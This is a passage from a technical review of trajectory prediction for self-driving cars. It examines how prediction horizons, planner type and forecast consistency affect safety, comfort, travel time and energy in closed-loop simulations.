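Simple mechanics explains why comfort needs so much more warning than safety. If a car at speed $v$ learns of the pedestrian $T$ seconds before it would reach them, it is $vT$ metres away. Stopping within that distance at a constant rate requires a deceleration of

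$$a=\frac{v}{2T}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car with 1.6 seconds of warning must brake at 4.3 m/s², more than twice the limit for "highly uncomfortable" braking. It needs 3.7 seconds of warning to stay below that limit and 7.8 seconds to stop comfortably. The planner does not brake at a constant rate, and it needed even more warning to maximize the share of its braking that was comfortable. With a 15-second horizon, that share was 81% of its braking time at 50 km/h.

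Travel time was worst with horizons of about 2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the pedestrian delayed the car by 17.5% with a 1.8-second horizon and by 9.8% with an 8-second horizon. This is probably because a car with a short horizon brakes hard at the last moment and then has to speed up again, while a car with more warning can slow a little and let the pedestrian cross.

Horizons beyond 10 to 15 seconds brought no further benefit, but this may be because the computer was too slow. In one run with a 20-second horizon, the planner updated its path fewer than 10 times a second instead of the intended 20, and the car's acceleration swung up and down. The planner also planned as far ahead as the predictions reached, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of a longer horizon came from the longer forecast and how much from the longer plan.

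### From several goals to one horizon

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues use these results to define two horizons for each goal: a required horizon, which is the shortest that is good enough, and an optimal one. For safety, both are the shortest horizon without collisions. For comfort, the required horizon is the one that minimizes highly uncomfortable braking, and the optimal horizon is the one with the most comfortable braking. For travel time, the required horizon is the shortest that comes within 15% of the best efficiency.

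The overall required horizon is the shortest at which every goal does at least as well as at its own required horizon. Sometimes there isn't one. At 50 km/h, the horizons long enough for comfort made the car too slow to meet the travel-time requirement. The designers then have to relax a requirement or accept a compromise, which the optimal horizon provides:

$$o=\max\Big(o_{\text{safety}},\ \arg\min_h\sum_{s}\sum_{m}w_s\,w_m\big(\tilde f_m(h,s)-\tilde f_m(o_m^s,s)\big)^2\Big)$$

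Here $\tilde f_m(h,s)$ is the score, from 0 to 100, for goal $m$ with horizon $h$ in scenario $s$, and $o_m^s$ is the horizon that gives the highest score for that goal in that scenario. The weight $w_s$ is based on how often scenario $s$ occurs, and $w_m$ on how much goal $m$ matters. The formula selects the horizon whose scores fall least short of the best ones. Safety has no weight because it can't be traded against the other goals, and the horizon can never be shorter than safety requires.

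Suppose a delivery van and a passenger shuttle have the same planner and these invented scores for a single scenario. The van's operator weights travel time at 1 and comfort at 0, while the shuttle's operator weights travel time at 0.25 and comfort at 1.

| Horizon | Comfort | Travel time | Shortfall, van | Shortfall, shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 40 | 85 | 225 | 2,556 |
| 8 s | 70 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
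| 12 s | 90 | 85 | 225 | 56 |

The van's best horizon is 8 seconds and the shuttle's is 12. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues found a similar gap from their simulation results. A driverless food delivery vehicle that drives mostly at 50 km/h needs a horizon of at least 4.4 seconds and does best with 7.9. A taxi whose passenger is in no hurry needs at least 10 seconds and does best with 14.8. For general city driving, with comfort and travel time equally important, no horizon meets every requirement, and the best compromise is 11.8 seconds.

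Suppose predictor A forecasts the next five seconds very accurately, and predictor B forecasts the next ten with slightly larger errors over the first five. A leaderboard with a five-second horizon would rank A first. The delivery company could use A, but the taxi company would need B.

Public datasets have much shorter prediction horizons than the taxi needs. Of the 14 that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues list, three have a horizon of 3 seconds, ten have one between 4.8 and 6 seconds, and Waymo's has the longest, at 8 seconds. All of them cover the 1.6 seconds needed to avoid a collision in this scenario, but only Waymo's reaches the best horizon for food delivery. The models in Waymo's scaling study come closer to what the taxi needs, forecasting 11 seconds ahead from the company's own recordings.

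### What perfect predictions leave out

These horizons are probably too long for real predictors. Fifteen seconds before reaching the crossing point, an average pedestrian in the study is still 20 metres away from it. A perfect prediction includes this person stepping into the road, but a real predictor may have no sign of it yet. In the 2022 tests, MotionCNN's final error for pedestrians grew from 0.2 m at 1.1 seconds to 3 m at 7.6 seconds, roughly the width of a lane. A car that braked gently for everyone who might cross in 15 seconds would hardly move through a busy street. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave accuracy requirements for later work. They also chose the 15% tolerance for travel time by looking at where the curves levelled off, so the 4.4 seconds for food delivery depends on their judgement.

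Looking further ahead can make driving worse when predictions are imperfect. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) simulated a truck on a three-lane motorway among vehicles that react to it. Their planner optimises over one to five short steps and adds an estimate of the costs that will arise afterwards. One version got this estimate by simulating the traffic 10 or 20 steps further. When the planner optimised over two or more steps, the truck crashed in 0 to 2% of drives with the 10-step simulation and in 2 to 4% with the 20-step one. The researchers attribute the difference to prediction errors that build up over the simulation.

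Another version used a neural network that had learned from experience to estimate the later costs. With three steps and this network, the truck had no collisions and an average cost of 329, against 754 for a planner with five steps and no estimate. The costs varied so much between the 100 drives that chance could explain the difference, and the truck with the network also drove about 1.5 m/s slower. Still, the result suggests that the horizon depends on the planner as well as the application, because some planners can work with a shorter forecast. The predictor in all these tests assumed constant acceleration, which had the lowest position error of the methods the researchers tried over such short horizons.

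### Comfort when another car cuts in

Cut-ins are a common cause of hard braking on larger roads. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) cites a finding that 20.6% of cut-ins in Shanghai leave less than 1.5 seconds to a collision. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, such cut-ins can cause acceleration swings of more than 3 m/s². According to the paper, the system disengages in around 40% of cases.

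Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, simulated a car that moves into the ego vehicle's lane to get past a slower one. Without prediction, the ego vehicle ignored the other car until it had entered the lane, started braking about one second before impact, and crashed. With prediction, it responded 2.5 seconds earlier and avoided the collision, either by braking or by changing lanes itself. The researchers compared the three seconds before the moment of the crash:

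| Measure | No prediction | Early braking | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration (m/s²) | 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Jerk, root mean square (m/s³) | 4.67 | 1.93 | 0.57 |
| Weighted acceleration, ISO 2631 (m/s²) | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.53 |

The root mean square is a kind of average that gives large values extra weight. ISO 2631, a vibration standard, weights motion by how sensitive people are to its frequency.

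Whether early braking made the ride more comfortable depends on the measure. Jerk fell by 59%, but the ISO figure fell by only 7%, and braking still peaked at 4.4 m/s², far above the Eindhoven group's limit for highly uncomfortable braking. Both groups cite experiments by de Winkel and colleagues on acceleration, jerk and discomfort. According to Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, the results cast doubt on the ISO models, and acceleration was the main source of discomfort. An operator who wants a smooth ride therefore has to choose a measure of smoothness as well as a predictor.

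The lane change was by far the gentlest response, but it needs a free lane, and Manzour and colleagues tested it on a wider road than the other two responses. For each strategy, they report figures from one representative run out of three. They also compared a car with a predictor to a car without one, so the results don't show how much a more accurate predictor would help.

### Better predictions in highway merging

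Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Prediction with Observations of Variable-Length for Motion Planning*, compared predictors of different accuracy. They trained a transformer network on drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits. Its error when predicting five seconds ahead was 1.75 m, compared with 2.82 m for a predictor that assumes constant velocity. They then planned the paths of 97 merging vehicles in five-second simulations, once with each predictor and once with the other vehicles' true future movements.

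| Measure | Constant velocity | Network | True future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk, all traffic (m/s³) | 4.87 | 4.82 | 4.80 |
| Force, all traffic (kN) | 9.13 | 8.99 | 8.97 |
| Jerk, vehicles within 3 m (m/s³) | 5.61 | 4.50 | 4.32 |
| Force, vehicles within 3 m (kN) | 12.65 | 10.98 | 10.95 |

Compared with constant-velocity prediction, the network reduced jerk by 1.0% across all traffic, defined as vehicles up to 50 metres from the planned path. The paper's text reports a 4.80% reduction in force for the same traffic, but the figures in its table give 1.5%. (The 4.80 may be a copying slip, since the table has the same value for jerk when the true future is used in place of a prediction.) When other vehicles came within 3 metres, which Mozaffari and colleagues treat as dense traffic, jerk fell by 19.8% and force by 13.2%. A safety measure based on time to collision improved by 9% overall and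 19% at close range.

These results support the Eindhoven argument, since the same gain in accuracy hardly improves driving on an open motorway but improves it considerably in a tight merge. They also suggest that, with this planner, removing the remaining 1.75 m of prediction error may make little further difference. At close range, the network achieved 86% of the improvement in jerk that perfect predictions would have brought, and 98% of the improvement in force.

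The force figures are a poor guide to fuel use, although Mozaffari and colleagues present them as a measure of fuel efficiency. They include braking force as well as throttle force, and braking burns no fuel. They also leave out speed, although the same force takes twice the power at twice the speed. An average of 9 kN would accelerate a 1,500 kg car at 6 m/s², so unless the simulated vehicle was very heavy, these merges were much harsher than ordinary driving.

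### Fuel and energy

A better measure multiplies the driving force by the speed and ignores braking. Two studies of energy-saving cruise control use this formula for the energy per kilogram of vehicle:

$$w=\int v\,\max\big(0,\ \dot v+r(v)\big)\,dt$$

Here $\dot v$ is the acceleration and $r(v)$ is the deceleration that air and rolling resistance would cause. The formula leaves out energy recovered by braking, so it overstates the losses of a hybrid or electric car.

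Saving fuel requires long forecasts. The most fuel-efficient way to slow down is to coast, but with the resistance values in these studies, a car takes nearly 40 seconds to coast from 20 to 16 m/s. With less warning, it has to lose some energy by braking.

Shen, Dollar and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-efficient Reactive and Predictive Connected Cruise Control*, simulated a car following recorded human drivers. One controller predicted that the vehicle directly ahead would keep its speed. Another received the position and speed of a vehicle further ahead by radio, and used the Intelligent Driver Model to predict how the drivers in between would respond. The two forecasts were about equally accurate up to four seconds, and the second was more accurate beyond that. The car used 12% less energy with the second forecast when traffic changed speed in steps and 30% less in congestion, but there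 was little difference in free-flowing traffic. A leaderboard with a three-second horizon would probably have rated the two forecasts as equal.

Only part of the savings came from prediction. A simpler controller that reacted to the radio signal without forecasting used 29% less energy in congestion than a similar controller without radio. Adding forecasts reduced energy use by a further 12%. Using recorded traffic is less of a problem here than in city driving, because drivers seldom react to the car behind them.

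Cut-ins disturb this kind of driving, since an energy-saving car tends to leave a large gap in front. He and Li (2024), in *Eco-driving Accounting for Interactive Cut-in Vehicles*, added a predictor that estimates whether a driver in the next lane is cautious, or assertive and expecting the ego vehicle to yield. Their controller used 10.5% less energy with an assertive driver and 32.2% less with a cautious one than an energy-saving controller that considered only the vehicle ahead. For a 1,500 kg car, the savings are about 11 and 20 kilojoules per cut-in, respectively.

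He and Li tested a single 15-second scenario, running it ten times for each type of driver. Apart from some random noise, the simulated driver followed the same decision model that the controller used to predict it, an advantage the predictor wouldn't have with real people. When the other car was going to slip in behind, the controller ignored it and drove exactly as before.

Other energy studies report savings that have little to do with better forecasts. *Eco-Driving Control for Electric Vehicles with Multi-Speed Transmission* (2026) describes a controller that uses traffic predictions for the next 10 seconds, longer than any of the public datasets allow, and leaves extra room where they are uncertain. Its savings of 11 to 12% come from a three-speed gearbox, and the single-speed car used for comparison had the same forecasts. In *Practical Implementation and Experimental Validation of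 an Optimal Control based Eco-Driving System* (2024), speed advice on real roads cut energy use by an average of 4.6% over nine trips, as calculated from recorded speeds with a model of a Renault Zoe. The advice was based on speed limits and traffic lights as well as the vehicle ahead, so the contribution of prediction is unknown. None of these studies measured the fuel or electricity that a real car used with predictors of different accuracy.

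### Keeping predictors comparable

If every team sets its own criteria, nobody can tell whether one predictor is better than another. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues concede that a single average makes comparison easy. A developer could also abuse separate criteria by choosing the weights after seeing the results. Splitting a test into many categories leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the scores less reliable.

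A shared test could avoid much of this by keeping the recordings and error measures the same for everyone and publishing the results by situation and horizon. Each team could then calculate the average that fits its own traffic and choose a predictor accordingly. In the 2022 results for vehicles, the LSTM has the lower average error when fewer than about 43% of the trajectories are of the kind in Waymo's challenge, and MotionCNN does when the share is higher. The test would also need to report each predictor's training data, or the MotionCNN reversal could happen again unnoticed.

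Closed-loop tests could report collisions, deceleration, jerk, travel time and energy separately, alongside the overall score. Including results for constant-velocity and perfect predictions, as Mozaffari and colleagues did, would show how much room for improvement remains in each situation. Longer recordings would also help, since nobody can check a 12-second forecast against an 8-second recording. Teams could publish the weight they give each criterion before the test, to guard against choosing weights that favor their results. Some criteria, such as not hitting pedestrians, need not vary between applications, even if comfort standards may differ between a delivery van and a taxi.

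## How the planner changes what counts as a good prediction

The right predictor depends on the planner as well as on the vehicle's job. Suppose a predictor gives the car in the driveway a 51% probability of pulling out and a 49% probability of staying, and a tenth of a second later the probabilities swap. A planner that uses only the most probable future receives two opposite forecasts, while one that uses both futures receives almost the same information twice. The swap doesn't change minADE or minFDE, whichever planner is used. If such differences matter much in practice, a predictor's rank is of little use without knowing which planner it will work with.

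Bouzidi and colleagues tested this in *Closing the Loop* by running every predictor with two planners.

### Planning around the most probable path

The simpler planner, MPCC (model predictive contouring control), uses only the most probable predicted path for each road user. It relies on replanning every tenth of a second to cope with wrong forecasts.

The planner also adds a cost for coming close to a predicted position. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty*, write this cost as

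$$J^p=q\sum_{o}\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta x_o}{l_o}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\Delta y_o}{w_o}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\Delta x_o$ and $\Delta y_o$ are the lengthwise and sideways distances to road user $o$, $l_o$ and $w_o$ are generous estimates of its length and width, and $q$ is a weight. With a width of 2 m, driving alongside another car costs $0.37q$ at a sideways distance of 2 m and $0.02q$ at 4 m. The ego vehicle therefore leaves extra room where it has room to spare, which makes a small prediction error less dangerous.

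This margin doesn't help much if the planner uses the wrong mode. If "stays" is the most probable future, the plan makes no allowance for the car pulling out. A planner could look for one plan that is safe in every predicted future, but this tends to make the car overcautious, and it may not move at all. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to the planner ignoring information it will soon have. An experienced driver knows that it will soon be clear whether the other car is turning or crossing, and so doesn't have to prepare for both all the way to the junction.

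### Keeping several plans open

A contingency planner takes into account that this information will arrive soon. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the driveway is 40 metres ahead. If the other car blocks the lane, the ego vehicle needs steady braking at 2.8 m/s² to stop in time. A planner that plans for the worst case brakes that hard at once. A contingency planner might brake at 1.5 m/s² for one second and then decide. If the other car has stayed where it was, the ego vehicle has lost only 1.5 m/s of speed. If the other car has pulled out, the ego vehicle can still stop in the remaining 26 metres by braking at 3.5 m/s².

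*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes RBMPCC, the contingency planner that *Closing the Loop* later used. For each predicted mode, the planner calculates where the car could be at each moment without hitting anyone, given the car's speed and acceleration limits. These areas form a driving corridor.

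Planning separately for every corridor would take too long, so the planner merges corridors that are nearly the same. To measure how similar two corridors are, it divides the area they share by the total area they cover at each time step, then multiplies the results over the whole plan. The test is strict, since two corridors that overlap by 95% at each of 41 steps score only 0.12. A merged corridor contains only the space that is safe in both futures, so merging doesn't discard any predicted mode.

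Each remaining corridor becomes a branch $s$, and its probability $\pi_s$ is the sum of the probabilities of its modes. The planner then optimises all the branches together:

$$\min\ \sum_{s}\pi_s\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}J_k(z_{k,s},u_{k,s})\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_{k,i}=u_{k,j}\ \text{ for all branches } i,j \text{ and } k\le k_b$$

The condition makes the controls identical in every branch up to the branching time $k_b$, because the car can't yet tell which future will happen. After that, each branch has its own plan.

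The branching time has to be long enough for the other driver's intention to become clear, but the car can't wait indefinitely. In the driveway example, if the self-driving car held its speed for two seconds, it would have 10 metres left and would need to brake at 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. In a simulated intersection with 12 other road users, the planner estimated that the situation would take 1.7 seconds to become clear, but its preferred corridors allowed only 0.9 seconds. It switched to a more cautious corridor that allowed more time, and it completed the turn. In the same scene, the single-path planner crashed, and a planner that used one plan for all the futures got stuck at the entrance.

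The same study compared the planners in 100 random merges among three other vehicles, which followed the Intelligent Driver Model and so could react:

| Planner | Completed | Aborted | Collided | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable path only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.84 | 1.63 |
| One plan for four futures | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.40 | 1.28 |
| Contingency, two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.17 | 1.06 |

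A split as uneven as six collisions to none would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The middle-row planner builds its corridor the same way as the contingency planner, so comparing the two shows the benefit of keeping separate plans. With separate plans, the car abandoned fewer merges and drove faster. Adding a third branch brought almost no further improvement.

Some planners need to know how other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle's actions. In the framework of *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021), the other driver's behaviour can depend on which branch the ego vehicle follows. The predictor then has to forecast what the other driver will do if the ego vehicle brakes and what they will do if it doesn't. Only one of these forecasts can be checked against a recording, because the human driving the ego vehicle either braked or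 didn't.

### The predictors and the scenes

*Closing the Loop* tested three learned predictors: MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot. For each, Bouzidi and colleagues also built a "Mini" version with fewer or narrower layers, which cut the number of parameters by 86%, 74% and 50% respectively. They trained all six models on four datasets and tested them in driving scenes from a fifth, nuPlan.

The experiments also included an oracle predictor and two kinematic predictors, which ignore the map and the other traffic. One kinematic predictor assumes constant velocity. The other produces six possible futures for the contingency planner by varying how the road user turns, accelerates or brakes.

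Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the researchers looked for scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user would reach the same spot at nearly the same time. They estimated each one's arrival time by dividing its distance to the spot by its speed, and kept scenes in which the two times differed by three seconds or less. For example, a car 30 metres away at 10 m/s would arrive in three seconds and a pedestrian 3 metres away at 1.5 m/s in two, so the scene would qualify with a difference of one second. They selected 50 scenes, including merges, lane changes, pedestrian crossings and intersections. The other road users did not react to the ego vehicle.

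The table gives nuPlan scores from 0 to 1 and the number of scenes with an at-fault collision. The error is the minADE during the simulated drives.

| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Error (m) | Single-path score | Single-path collisions | Contingency score | Contingency collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 0 | 0.746 | 6 | 0.881 | 1 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 6 | 0.818 | 4 |
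| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 8 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 7 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.836 | 2 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.585 | 7 | 0.790 | 4 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.18 | 0.580 | 7 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Kinematic | – | 2.93 (constant velocity), 1.52 (six futures) | 0.697 | 9 | 0.748 | 2 |

### What changed with the planner

The kinematic predictor's rank changed most between planners. It tied with both versions of MTR for the best score apart from the oracle's when used with the single-path planner, but came last with the contingency planner.

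The two predictors tied on score, but the car collided in nine scenes with the kinematic predictor and in six with MTR. If all those scenes scored 0, the remaining scenes averaged 0.85 with the kinematic predictor and 0.79 with MTR. An operator who cared mainly about collisions would prefer MTR, although this difference in collisions could easily be chance.

Changing the planner affected the score more than changing the predictor. The contingency planner raised the score with every predictor, by between 0.05 and 0.23, while the scores of the six learned predictors differed by only 0.06 with that planner. Even the kinematic predictor scored slightly higher with the contingency planner (0.748) than perfect predictions did with the single-path planner (0.746).

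With perfect predictions, the single-path planner still collided in 12% of scenes. It may sometimes fail to find a safe path in time, and the replayed traffic doesn't make room for it. Another problem, described by Dauner and colleagues, is that road users in nuPlan's recordings can appear abruptly in front of the simulated car because the recording vehicle hadn't detected them earlier.

The oracle results also suggest that much of the contingency planner's advantage doesn't come from preparing for several futures. The oracle supplies only one future, so the planner has no alternatives to prepare for, but it still scored 0.135 higher than the single-path planner, compared with an average gain of 0.17 with the six learned predictors. Corridors may account for much of the advantage, because they give the optimiser simpler limits than the usual collision constraints. The car also drove a little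 more slowly with the contingency planner.

The contingency planner did not make the ride smoother in these scenes. With MTR, its average jerk was 0.28 m/s³, compared with 0.20 for the single-path planner. In the merging test, the contingency planner had reduced jerk by about a third. The other vehicles could react in that test, which may partly explain the different result.

### Smaller models

None of the smaller models drove much worse than its full-size version. Across the three designs and two planners, the largest drop was 0.005, and the largest gains were 0.039 for Wayformer-Mini with the single-path planner and 0.032 for MTR-Mini with the contingency planner. Because each smaller model has the same design as its full-size version, these comparisons avoid much of the confounding that Waymo's researchers object to.

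Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the large models may have overfitted to the open-loop benchmarks. On nuPlan's recordings, the two versions of Wayformer were about equally accurate, as were the two versions of MTR, so AutoBot is more informative about the value of accuracy. Its small version was less accurate on those recordings, with a minADE of 1.05 m against 0.69 m for the full version, but scored higher with the contingency planner, at 0.805 against 0.790. During the simulated drives, however, the two versions' errors differed by only 0.11 m.

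### Why an error of about a metre did little harm

For each scene and predictor, Bouzidi and colleagues also compared the prediction error during the drive with the loss in score relative to the oracle, sorting the drives into four groups by error. With the contingency planner, driving got worse only once the average error reached about 1.3 m, but with the single-path planner they found no clear decline even at larger errors.

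A planner can tolerate such errors partly because they build up late in the forecast. MTR's error during the drives averaged 0.94 m but was 2.20 m six seconds into the forecast. An error that averages 1.3 m over six seconds is only about 0.4 m after one second if it grows in proportion to time, and by then the planner has replaced its plan ten times. The contingency planner's plans covered only four seconds in the paper that introduced it. If *Closing the Loop* used the same setting, errors in the last two seconds of the forecast had no direct effect on the plan.

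Many errors also leave the corridor almost unchanged. If a car in the next lane is 1.3 m further ahead than predicted, the ego vehicle can usually follow the same path. But an error of the same size can be dangerous if a pedestrian predicted to be on the pavement is actually in the road.

The 1.3 m figure also depends on how the researchers grouped the drives, and is probably the boundary of a group. All six learned predictors had average errors below it, and both kinematic predictors had errors above it. Driving may have become worse beyond 1.3 m because many of those forecasts ignored the map and the other traffic, rather than because the errors were larger. The researchers also counted any drive that beat the oracle as equal to it.

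### Forecasts that flip between modes

With the single-path planner, small changes in probability can cause large changes in the plan. Suppose the planner brakes at 2 m/s² when "pulls out" is more probable and holds its speed when "stays" is more probable. If the more probable prediction changes every half second and the planner takes that long to apply or release the brakes, the jerk is 4 m/s³. Passengers feel the car brake repeatedly, even if the other car never moves. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns that unstable forecasts can also cause sudden steering.

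Flipping can also make the optimisation harder. A numerical optimiser often starts from the previous plan and improves it step by step. If a predicted path suddenly shifts, the previous plan may run straight through it, and the optimiser may not find a good replacement in time. Bouzidi and colleagues show a drive in which the forecasts jumped between behaviours, the car drove jerkily and the planner had trouble reaching a solution.

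The contingency planner reacts less to a flip, because a change from 51% to 49% barely changes the weights of its branches. It may benefit from a predictor that forecasts several possible futures. In one scene, Wayformer's forecasts included a possible lane change by another vehicle, and the car drove more carefully, with a braking plan ready.

To measure temporal consistency, Bouzidi and colleagues compared the endpoints of successive forecasts:

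$$TC=\frac{\left|\hat{x}_{t|N}-\hat{x}_{t+1|N-1}\right|}{v_t}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t|N}$ is the position the predictor forecasts at time $t$ for $N$ steps ahead, and $\hat{x}_{t+1|N-1}$ is the forecast it makes one step later for the same moment. Dividing by the road user's speed $v_t$ gives a value in seconds, and lower is better. The kinematic predictors scored about 1, the two versions of MTR and Wayformer between 2.6 and 3.2, AutoBot 5.5 and AutoBot-Mini 6.1.

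The AutoBots were also the worst predictors for the single-path planner. Across the eight rows of results, the correlation between inconsistency and that planner's score is −0.96. Among the learned predictors, each extra second of inconsistency was associated with a score 0.035 lower for the single-path planner and 0.012 lower for the contingency planner.

This doesn't establish that inconsistency caused the poor driving. The AutoBots were also the least accurate learned predictors during the drives, and they had the worst minNLL. Bouzidi and colleagues think the AutoBots' modes may have had similar probabilities, so that their order changed easily. Average jerk was only slightly higher with AutoBot than with MTR (0.21 against 0.20 m/s³), so repeated hard braking can't have been common. AutoBot's single-path score was 0.112 lower than MTR's, and its one extra collision accounts for at most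 0.02 of that. The rest must come from other parts of the score, such as time to collision, comfort limits or leaving the drivable area.

The measure may also give too much weight to slow road users. MTR's value of 2.61 seconds would mean that the predicted endpoint for a car at 10 m/s moved by 26 metres every tenth of a second, which is implausible as an average. For a pedestrian moving at 0.1 m/s, a half-metre shift gives a value of 5 seconds, even though it may not affect the plan.

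A good predictor also has to change its forecast when it gets new information. A constant-velocity model is fairly consistent because it ignores most of the evidence about what people will do next. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of consistency that leaves room for a correction. For pairs of vehicles whose paths cross or merge, they check which one the predictor forecasts will go first. The order determines whether the line between the vehicles turns clockwise or anticlockwise as they pass. A predictor counts as consistent if its most probable order changes at most once.

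This measure is closer to what a planner needs, because two forecasts can have similar displacement errors while only one gets the order right. Hugenholtz and colleagues tested four predictors on nuScenes and found that the predictors sometimes failed to predict the right order even just before it became inevitable. Some forecasts also showed mode collapse, meaning they included only one order, which leaves a contingency planner with no branch for the other.

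### Why an earlier study found little effect

In 2023, Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between temporal consistency and driving performance. They measured consistency by comparing the overlapping parts of forecasts made one frame apart, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues compared only the endpoints and divided by speed. This difference could explain some of the conflict between their results.

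The driving scores are unlikely to explain it. Comfort makes up a third of the 2023 score but an eighth of the weighted average in nuPlan's score. If unstable forecasts had made the ride rough in the 2023 study, its score should have shown this more clearly than nuPlan's would.

A better explanation is that the planners used different parts of the forecast. Tran and colleagues' RVO planner looks only a short time ahead and carries no plan over from one step to the next. DESPOT, their tree-search planner, uses the predictor to get the next position at each step of its search. If the forecast for a parked car flips between "stays" and "pulls out at 2 m/s²", the predicted position changes by only 1 centimetre after a tenth of a second, but by 36 metres after six seconds. MPCC plans several seconds ahead around a single predicted path, so such a flip affects it much more than RVO or DESPOT.

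The choice of predictors may also have mattered, since four of the eight in the 2023 study forecast only one path and so had no modes to switch between. The car never went faster than 6 m/s, which gave it more time to correct its plan. Both studies had only about eight predictors, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed in one and looked too large in the other.

A clearer test would change only how often the forecasts flip. A researcher could swap a predictor's two most probable modes in half of all time steps, either at random or in long unbroken stretches. The average error would be about the same in both versions, but the forecasts would flip far more often in the random one. If the theory is right, the car should drive worse with random swaps than with long stretches when the planner is MPCC, and about equally well with either when it is RVO.

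### How much 50 scenes can show

In a 50-scene test, each collision changes the collision rate by 2 percentage points. With the contingency planner, the car had four collisions using MTR (8%) and one using MTR-Mini (2%). By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would split five collisions at least this unevenly between two sets of 50 drives about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 19% for MTR and 0.1% to 11% for MTR-Mini.

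That test treats the two sets of scenes as separate, but both predictors drove in the same 50. A paired test would be more suitable because it considers only the scenes in which one predictor led to a collision and the other didn't. The published totals don't identify those scenes, but they limit the possible results. If MTR also collided in the scene where MTR-Mini did, MTR has three such collisions to MTR-Mini's none, and the p-value is 0.25. If the collisions all happened in different scenes, the count is four to one and the p-value is 0.38. The difference could be chance in either case. An unpaired test would need about 200 scenes per predictor for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between collision rates of 8% and 2%.

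MTR-Mini's higher score depends on the same few collisions. Assuming every scene with a collision scored 0, the other scenes averaged 0.89 with MTR and 0.87 with MTR-Mini. The results are good evidence that a car can drive about as well with a much smaller predictor in these scenes, but not that it drives better with one.

They also don't show that accuracy stops mattering. Among the six learned predictors, those with lower error during the drives tended to have a higher contingency score (correlation −0.68). With only six points, this could be chance, and it depends on the two AutoBots, but it is just as possible that accuracy really helps.

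The evidence that the planner matters is stronger. In 400 drives each, the single-path planner had 55 collisions and the contingency planner had 19. The contingency planner had fewer collisions with every predictor. The drives aren't independent tests, because each planner drove the same 50 scenes eight times and a few difficult scenes may account for many of the collisions. But the result agrees with the merging test, which used different scenes and traffic that could react.

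The traffic in *Closing the Loop* was non-reactive, so the dynamics gap can't explain why the kinematic predictor tied for first place with one planner and came last with the other. But replayed traffic may put learned predictors at a disadvantage. If the human driver in the recording let another car go first and the simulated ego vehicle doesn't, a learned predictor may correctly forecast that a real driver would brake, but the recorded car will keep going. The kinematic predictor assumes constant velocity, so it never forecasts braking and doesn't make this mistake. *Closing the Loop* selected scenes in which two road users would arrive at nearly the same time, which is where this problem is most likely. Learned predictors might therefore compare better with the kinematic one in reactive traffic.

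## Whether offline scores of the car's own path track its driving

*Closing the Loop* tested predictors of other road users, but many studies in this dispute tested models that predict the self-driving car's own path. These models turn camera images or object positions into a steering angle or a path, and their offline error is the difference between that output and what a human driver did. Researchers have repeatedly found that this error is a poor predictor of how well a model drives, and have developed better offline scores in response.

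These findings apply only partly to predictors. A driving model's errors directly affect the car's path and can build up, as NVIDIA's lane-keeping tests suggested, whereas a planner can drive well despite some of a predictor's errors. Offline error could therefore be a worse guide to driving for a driving model than for a predictor.

Recorded driving causes problems for both kinds of model, though, because most of it is uneventful and it contains only situations that a human driver got into.

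### Similar errors, different driving

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car in the city simulator CARLA. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and output a steering angle. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. The researchers measured the steering error on recorded expert driving, then had the networks attempt 25 trips in a town not used in training.

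Among the better half of the results, the absolute correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39. Two networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large error in a turn, but it was too brief to affect the average much. More training data could also raise the error while improving the driving. In the town used for training, a network trained on 5 hours of driving had an error of 0.0005 and completed 60% of its trips, while one trained on 25 hours had an error of 0.0007 and completed 76%.

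Changing the test recordings helped more than changing the error formula. The best formula, which scored only whether the network steered left, right or straight on, raised the correlation to 0.65. Adding images from two side cameras, which faced 30 degrees left and right, raised the correlation to 0.77 even with squared error. The side cameras show roughly what a car would see if it were pointing the wrong way, so the test included recovering from a mistake. An equivalent test for a predictor would use scenes in which the ego vehicle has done something the human driver did not.

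### Opposite rankings in nuPlan

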